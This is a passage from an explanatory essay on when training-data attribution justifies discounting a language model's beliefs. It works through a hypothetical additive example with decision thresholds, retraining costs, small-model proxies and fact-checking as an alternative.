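A pass should raise confidence only from 93% to 94% here. Someone who took it as proof that a belief didn't depend on the releases would be 95% confident, which is only slightly too high. But in the earlier case, where half the beliefs depended on their suspect source, the same mistake would make them overconfident by 15 points.

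The harm is greater if a pass replaces another check. Suppose toxicologists used to review all 1,000 beliefs and caught 80% of the false ones, missing about 15. To save money, the company now sends them only the flagged beliefs. It therefore relies on the 49 false beliefs that passed and about five that the toxicologists miss, for a total of 54, more than three times as many as before. Most of these never depended on the press releases, so even a perfect attribution method would have passed them.

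The missed beliefs may also be unusually harmful. Repetition can prevent attribution from identifying a claim's source, so the missed claims may be the ones that manufacturers promoted most heavily, and many people are likely to ask about those.

Missed documents can also mislead developers. If a method finds only 30 of the 40 press releases and the developer removes those, the model may still learn the claim from the other 10, and the developer may wrongly conclude that the belief never depended on the manufacturer. Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in labelling errors made their filter much less effective. They could compensate by filtering more aggressively, but this also made the models worse at the subjects they wanted to keep. Even if all 40 press releases are removed, the belief can return. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still use the unwanted information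 when it was in the prompt, so a model that searches the web could pick up the claim from press releases it finds there.

### Why errors with a shared cause are worse

The 171 wrong flags could be spread across many topics or concentrated in a few. Suppose the 1,000 beliefs cover 50 topics, with 20 beliefs each, and one belief in every topic depends on the suspect source. If the method's errors are unrelated to one another, it will wrongly flag three or four beliefs in a typical topic. But a method misled by wording, as TRAK was by the lookalike documents, may make the same mistake throughout a topic. It could reach the same total by wrongly flagging all 19 independent beliefs in nine topics and none in the other 41.

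At the same error rate, wrong discounts can do more harm when they occur together, because beliefs on the same topic often support one another. Suppose a model gives three reasons to think brellin is safe: animal trials found no harm, the body breaks it down quickly, and it closely resembles a sugar that people have eaten for centuries. None of these beliefs depends on the press releases. A company that loses one reason can still rely on the other two, but it has to start again if it loses all three. If the errors are independent, the chance that the method wrongly flags all three is 0.18³, or about 0.6%. If the errors always occur together, the chance is 18%, about 30 times as high.

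Training-data filters show how errors can concentrate on particular subjects. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four pretraining filters and three guardrails, models that block harmful text while a system is in use. It compared them on web sentences that at least one of the filters had flagged. A filter based on a list of sexual words flagged 77% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. It also flagged 99% of the sentences about Central Americans. Two of the guardrails flagged more than 95% of those sentences, while two filters that use trained classifiers flagged 8% and 0.4%.

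Two people then read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. These percentages aren't general error rates, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and two readers are too few to settle what counts as harmful. But the errors clearly weren't spread evenly. Organisations on three continents built the three guardrails using different definitions of harm, yet all three guardrails flagged sentences about women and transgender people more often than sentences about men and cisgender people.

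Shared errors are at least easier to notice than scattered ones. If a method flags every belief about sweeteners, including the belief that sugar is sweet, the auditor has good reason to suspect the method and can correct many mistakes by finding one cause.

Some errors may be deliberate. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) and *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (2024) both report that an adversary can systematically distort attribution scores.

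### Safety warnings and product endorsements

So far, relying on a false belief has been worse than giving up a true one, because the belief was an endorsement. If the company wrongly believes that brellin is safe, its customers may fall ill, whereas if it wrongly gives up that belief, it only has to use another additive. A was therefore four times R, and the company needed to be at least 80% confident in the belief to rely on it.

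Suppose the model also warns that another additive, tarvole, damages the kidneys, and the suspect source is a publicity campaign by a rival manufacturer. If the company relies on a false warning, it avoids a harmless additive, which costs 1 unit. If it drops a true one, its customers may fall ill, which costs 4. A and R have swapped values, so the threshold falls from 80% to 20%.

This makes the warning much harder to discount. If half of the warnings that come from such campaigns are true, the company should heed this one even if it is certain that the model learned it from the rival. Dropping the warning could be reasonable only if fewer than 20% of such warnings were true. If 10% were true, and the other figures stayed the same, a flag would need a likelihood ratio of about 143 to justify dropping the warning. For an endorsement from an equally unreliable source, a ratio of about 4 would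 be enough.

Over the 1,000 beliefs, discounting also looks much worse for warnings than for endorsements. If the company dropped all 201 flagged warnings, it would save about 24 units by ignoring false ones and lose about 710 by ignoring true ones. An operator who applied one rule to every flagged belief would therefore treat endorsements too leniently or warnings too harshly. The operator could instead keep a warning and state its source: "A competitor says that tarvole damages the kidneys, and independent evidence is unclear." Cautious users could still avoid tarvole, so this would lose much less than deleting a true warning.

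However, a false warning about a vaccine or a heart drug can lead people to refuse a treatment they need, so relying on it may do as much harm as ignoring a true one. The auditor has to set A and R by asking what people will do if they believe the claim and if they don't.

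## When is it worth retraining before discounting?

After a flag with a likelihood ratio of 3.3, the food company is still 88% confident that brellin is safe. It needs only 80%, so it keeps relying on the belief. But before deciding, it could pay for a better test, which is to train new models without any of the press releases and ask them about brellin. The company would then be using attribution as a cheap first test to choose which beliefs are worth retraining for.

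### Two thresholds instead of one

Without a further test, the company should drop the belief if the probability of dependence is above one in three. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer showed that the option of testing replaces a single threshold like this with two. The company should keep the belief if the probability is below the lower threshold and drop it if the probability is above the upper one, in both cases without testing, because the result wouldn't change the decision. Between the two thresholds, it should run the test and follow the result.

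De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, explain how to calculate both thresholds from a test's error rates. If a patient's probability of disease is exactly at the lower threshold, a positive result raises it to the point where treatment becomes worthwhile. If it is exactly at the upper threshold, a negative result lowers it to that same point. In odds,

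lower threshold = odds at which one would act / likelihood ratio of a positive result

upper threshold = odds at which one would act / likelihood ratio of a negative result

Suppose the retraining test catches 80% of real dependences and gives a false alarm for 5% of other beliefs. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.05, or 16, and a negative result has one of 0.20/0.95, or 0.21. A probability of one in three is odds of 0.5, so the lower threshold is odds of 0.5/16, a probability of 3%, and the upper threshold is odds of 0.5/0.21, a probability of 70%. After the flag, the probability that the brellin belief depends on the releases is about 15%, which is between the two thresholds.

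The thresholds depend on the stakes. De Rooij and colleagues report a South African study that estimated them for a rapid genetic test in patients with HIV who might have tuberculosis. For a stable inpatient, testing was worthwhile when the probability of tuberculosis was between 8.2% and 97%. For an unstable one, whom a missed diagnosis could harm much more, the range was 0.08% to 23%. Similarly, a baby-food manufacturer should start testing at a lower probability of dependence than the food company, and should also drop a belief without testing at a lower probability.

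### What is the test worth?

The retraining test will be positive with probability 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.05, or about 16%. A positive result raises the probability of dependence to 74% and lowers the company's confidence to 0.62. A negative result lowers the probability of dependence to about 4% and raises confidence to 0.93.

A negative result doesn't reduce the company's expected loss, because the company was going to rely on the belief anyway. After a positive result, the expected loss from relying on the belief would be 0.38 × 4R, or about 1.53R, where R is the loss from giving up a true belief. The expected loss from dropping it would be 0.62R, which is 0.91R less. Positive results occur in 16% of cases, so the test is worth about 0.15R.

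This is why the range between the thresholds is only a first guide. De Rooij and colleagues warn that a costly or harmful test may not be worthwhile even between them, typically when the probability is barely above the lower one. We can include the cost by requiring the expected saving to exceed it:

| Cost of the test | Keep the belief below | Drop the belief above |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3% | 70% |
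| 0.1R | 11% | 60% |
| 0.2R | 19% | 51% |
| 0.3R | 27% | 41% |
| More than 0.375R | 33% | 33% |

If the test costs 0.1R, the company should test the flagged belief. If it costs 0.2R, the company should keep relying on the belief without testing it, because 15% is below the 19% threshold for testing. Above 0.375R, testing is never worthwhile, and the single threshold of one in three applies again.

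These figures assume a result is either positive or negative, but real results are graded. If every retrained model stops calling brellin safe, that is much stronger evidence than if just over half do. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, shows that treating graded tests as yes-or-no tests makes testing seem worthwhile over too narrow a range of prior probabilities. The cutoff for a positive result should depend on how likely the disease was before the test. For instance, an auditor who starts from a 2% probability of dependence could still benefit from retraining if they act only on an overwhelming result.

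### How many runs does the test need?

The answer depends on how large the effect of the releases is compared with retraining noise. If δ is the effect to be detected and s is the standard deviation of the output across seeds, the standard formula for comparing two averages gives

runs in each group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/δ)²

The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Detecting an effect of one seed standard deviation requires about 16 runs with the releases and 16 without. Detecting an effect half that size requires about 63 of each, because halving the effect quadruples the number of runs needed.

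Sharing seeds between the two groups can reduce this, because much of the noise then cancels out of the difference. With a correlation of r between paired outputs, the number of pairs is the number above multiplied by 1 − r:

| Correlation between paired runs | Pairs for an effect of one standard deviation | Pairs for half that effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 63 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 32 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 13 |

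With few pairs, a t-test needs about two more than this, because it also has to estimate the noise. In their leave-one-out test, Li and colleagues also switched off dropout and made the calculations reproducible, to keep paired runs as similar as possible. They compared every removal with the same full-data runs. An auditor with 20 suspect sources could do the same, and so train 16 + 20 × 16 = 336 models instead of 640.

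Using their noise correction, Vary and colleagues could estimate the usual five-seed linear datamodeling score just as accurately with two to five times fewer retrainings. This works for grading an attribution method because they can pool the noise over hundreds of training subsets. An auditor comparing one model's training data with and without the releases has only two subsets to pool over.

Detecting dependence can take more runs than detecting an effect. In the earlier table of five brellin seeds, the effect of the releases was large enough relative to the noise that two or three runs of each kind should reveal it. But the models trained without the releases had average log-odds of only 0.7, so by the same reasoning the auditor would need about ten such runs to be reasonably sure that the true average is positive.

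This second check needs fewer runs with the releases, since the comparison is with zero. The auditor should still train a few models with them to confirm that the training procedure reproduces the belief. If it doesn't, models trained without the releases will also fail to call brellin safe, and the auditor will wrongly attribute that to the releases' absence instead of a fault in the procedure.

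### One belief rarely justifies it

Suppose giving up a true belief costs the company $100,000. The retraining test is then worth up to about $15,000, or less than $500 for each of 32 runs. That might pay for fine-tuning a small model, but not for pretraining a large one. If the 32 runs cost $32 million, giving up a true belief would have to cost more than $200 million for the test to be worthwhile.

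Retraining is easier to justify when one set of retrained models tests many beliefs. In the earlier count of 1,000 beliefs, the attribution method flagged 201, of which 30 depended on press releases. The company could retrain without any of the manufacturers' releases and ask the new models about all 201. The test would correctly identify 24 of the 30 dependent beliefs and wrongly flag about nine others. Dropping only those 33 beliefs would avoid about 30 units of loss, where one unit is the loss from giving up a true belief.

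Retraining before dropping flagged beliefs lowers the company's total loss from 290 units to about 260, not counting the cost of training. Dropping every flagged belief without retraining raises it to 373. The attributions are therefore useful for choosing which beliefs to test, even though they are too weak to justify dropping beliefs on their own.

The company can also use the new models to test the 799 unflagged beliefs at almost no extra cost. But only 2.5% of those beliefs depend on the releases, which is below the lower threshold, and about 39 of the 55 positive results would be false alarms. The company should ignore positive results from this group unless they are unusually strong.

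Testing beliefs together has two drawbacks. First, Vary and colleagues point out that all queries share the same training runs, so the noise in their outputs is correlated. An unlucky set of seeds could lead us to wrongly discount many beliefs at once. Second, removing every manufacturer's releases tests whether a belief depends on all of them together. If the brellin belief disappears, it may be because hundreds of press releases taught the model to call additives safe in general, with brellin's own releases adding little.

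### Smaller models as stand-ins

The obvious way to retrain with less computing is to use a smaller model. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested whether changes in training data affect small and large language models in the same way. They trained models of several sizes on ten different datasets, such as Wikipedia text, scientific papers and books, and measured their losses on six test sets. The largest models had 760 million parameters. Models with 57 million parameters took 175 times less computing to train, so at that ratio all 32 runs of the retraining test would use less than a fifth of the computing of one full-size run.

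The small models' losses predicted the large models' losses very well on most of the six test sets. R², which is 1 for a perfect linear fit, was at least 0.97 on four sets and 0.89 on a fifth. The predictions were good even for some tasks on which the small models answered no better than chance. The exception was SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, where R² was 0.65. With even smaller models, which used 370 times less computing, the match was poor on both SQuAD and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

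Those two are probably the closest of the six to a question about brellin. The auditor also cares about a single question, and Khaddaj and colleagues found that agreement on individual questions was high for most items in HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, but weaker in SQuAD. Their changes to the training data were also much larger than removing 40 press releases.

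Small models can also replace large ones when computing attribution scores. Khaddaj and colleagues computed TRAK scores from small image classifiers and used them to predict the outputs of the largest ones. On ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, the linear datamodeling score fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 when they used a model 1,000 times smaller. Both scores are low, so a better attribution method might lose more accuracy from the switch.

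Training settings can matter as much as size. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 ways of preparing a pretraining dataset. At the usual learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the parameters, small models ranked the datasets differently from a larger model tuned separately for each one, with a rank correlation below 0.75. A slight change in learning rate could reverse which of two datasets looked better. Training the small models at much lower learning rates raised the correlation above 0.92. The paper recommends this for ranking whole datasets by average loss, though, and a small model trained at such low rates might never pick up a claim that appears in only 40 documents.

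*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that experiments on small models can't show by themselves that their results carry over to a large one. Somebody has to check at a larger scale. An auditor could test brellin at two or three sizes and see whether the effect of the releases stays steady, but applying a steady trend to the large model would still be extrapolation.

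A small-model test can be worth using in place of the full-size test even if it is unreliable. Suppose it catches only 60% of dependences and gives false alarms for 15% of other beliefs. It is then worth about 0.04R for the flagged brellin belief, roughly a quarter of what the full-size test is worth. But it takes only 1/175 of the compute, so it provides much more value per unit of compute.

### Training the finished model further

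An auditor who has downloaded a finished model may not know how to reproduce its training. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a check for this situation. It trains the finished model further on all the data, and separately on all the data except one example. The difference between the two outputs, averaged over random orderings of the data, measures how sensitive the model is to that example. The check subtracts the result of further training on all the data because a model that hasn't fully converged will change even if no example is removed.

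The study compared gradient-based methods with further-trained models on tabular data, CIFAR-10 images and short film reviews, averaging over 100 seeds. The first 10 or 20 seeds gave most of the benefit of averaging. Simple gradient comparisons matched the further-trained models well at first, but less well as training continued. Influence functions were steadier but never matched as closely as the gradient comparisons did at their best. All the methods matched much less closely on images and text than on tabular data.

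The procedure takes less compute than retraining from scratch, but Wei and colleagues say it measures sensitivity rather than what an example contributed, because nobody can go back in time to measure the contribution. A model that has already learned from the press releases that brellin is safe may keep believing it through much further training without them, so if the belief survives, the auditor has learned little about whether it would have formed if the releases had never been in the training data. If the belief fades without the releases but not with them, that is better evidence, though Wei and colleagues removed only single examples and leave groups to future work.

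König and colleagues explain why fine-tuning a model on the suspect documents can be a misleading shortcut for measuring how far they move its answer. Fine-tuning often repeats the same documents several times, whereas pretraining typically uses each one once and the model tends to forget what it saw early on. For this reason, privacy researchers who used fine-tuning in place of pretraining have overestimated how much models leak. An auditor who fine-tuned on brellin's releases would probably overestimate their influence too.

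### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Swapping fine-tuning datasets between models can help an auditor find out which stage of training produced a belief. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used this design to find out where language models get their cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own instruction datasets and on each other's, using three seeds per combination for a total of 12 runs. They then scored every model on 32 biases.

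Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. The silhouette score, which measures how well a grouping fits, was 0.104 when the researchers grouped models by pretraining, 0.028 when they grouped by fine-tuning data and 0.014 for random groups. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

The result is persuasive as a comparison but doesn't isolate the effect of the pretraining data, because OLMo and T5 also have different architectures. The researchers also fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and may have limited how far the biases could change. Three seeds are few for any single bias, since by the formula above, comparing three runs with three others reliably detects only effects larger than about 2.3 seed standard deviations.

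For brellin, the swap could save money by showing which stage of training to investigate. If the "safe" answer follows the fine-tuning data, the auditor can test the releases in that dataset with a few cheap fine-tuning runs. If it follows the pretrained model, the swap can't show which pretraining documents are responsible, and only pretraining without the releases would settle whether they caused the answer.

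### Checking the claim instead

All these tests are meant to show where the belief came from, but the company wants to know whether brellin is safe. It could ask a toxicologist to review the independent evidence.

Suppose the toxicologist catches 80% of false safety claims and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones. After the flag, the belief has about a 12% chance of being false. The review saves 0.12 × 0.80 × 4R by catching false claims and loses 0.88 × 0.05 × R by rejecting true ones. Its net value is about 0.33R, more than twice that of the retraining test. Even a perfect test of dependence would be worth only about 0.23R, because half of the beliefs that depend on press releases are true, and some false beliefs don't depend on them.

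A review will also often cost less than training dozens of models. When it does, a company with only one claim to settle should usually skip retraining. Attribution is still useful for deciding what to review first. If the company can afford to check only 201 of the 1,000 beliefs, the flagged ones include about 24 that are false, compared with about 15 in a random selection.

The review has to use evidence that doesn't come from the manufacturer, but a new additive may have no independent trials, and running one could take years. Retraining is more attractive in that case. It is also more attractive when a company must check thousands of claims and can test them all with the same retrained models.

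A developer also has a reason to retrain because a fact-check can show that the model is wrong about brellin but doesn't change the model. If the developer was already planning to train a new version, leaving out the releases adds little work, and the new model's answer gives evidence from a single run about whether the old belief depended on them.
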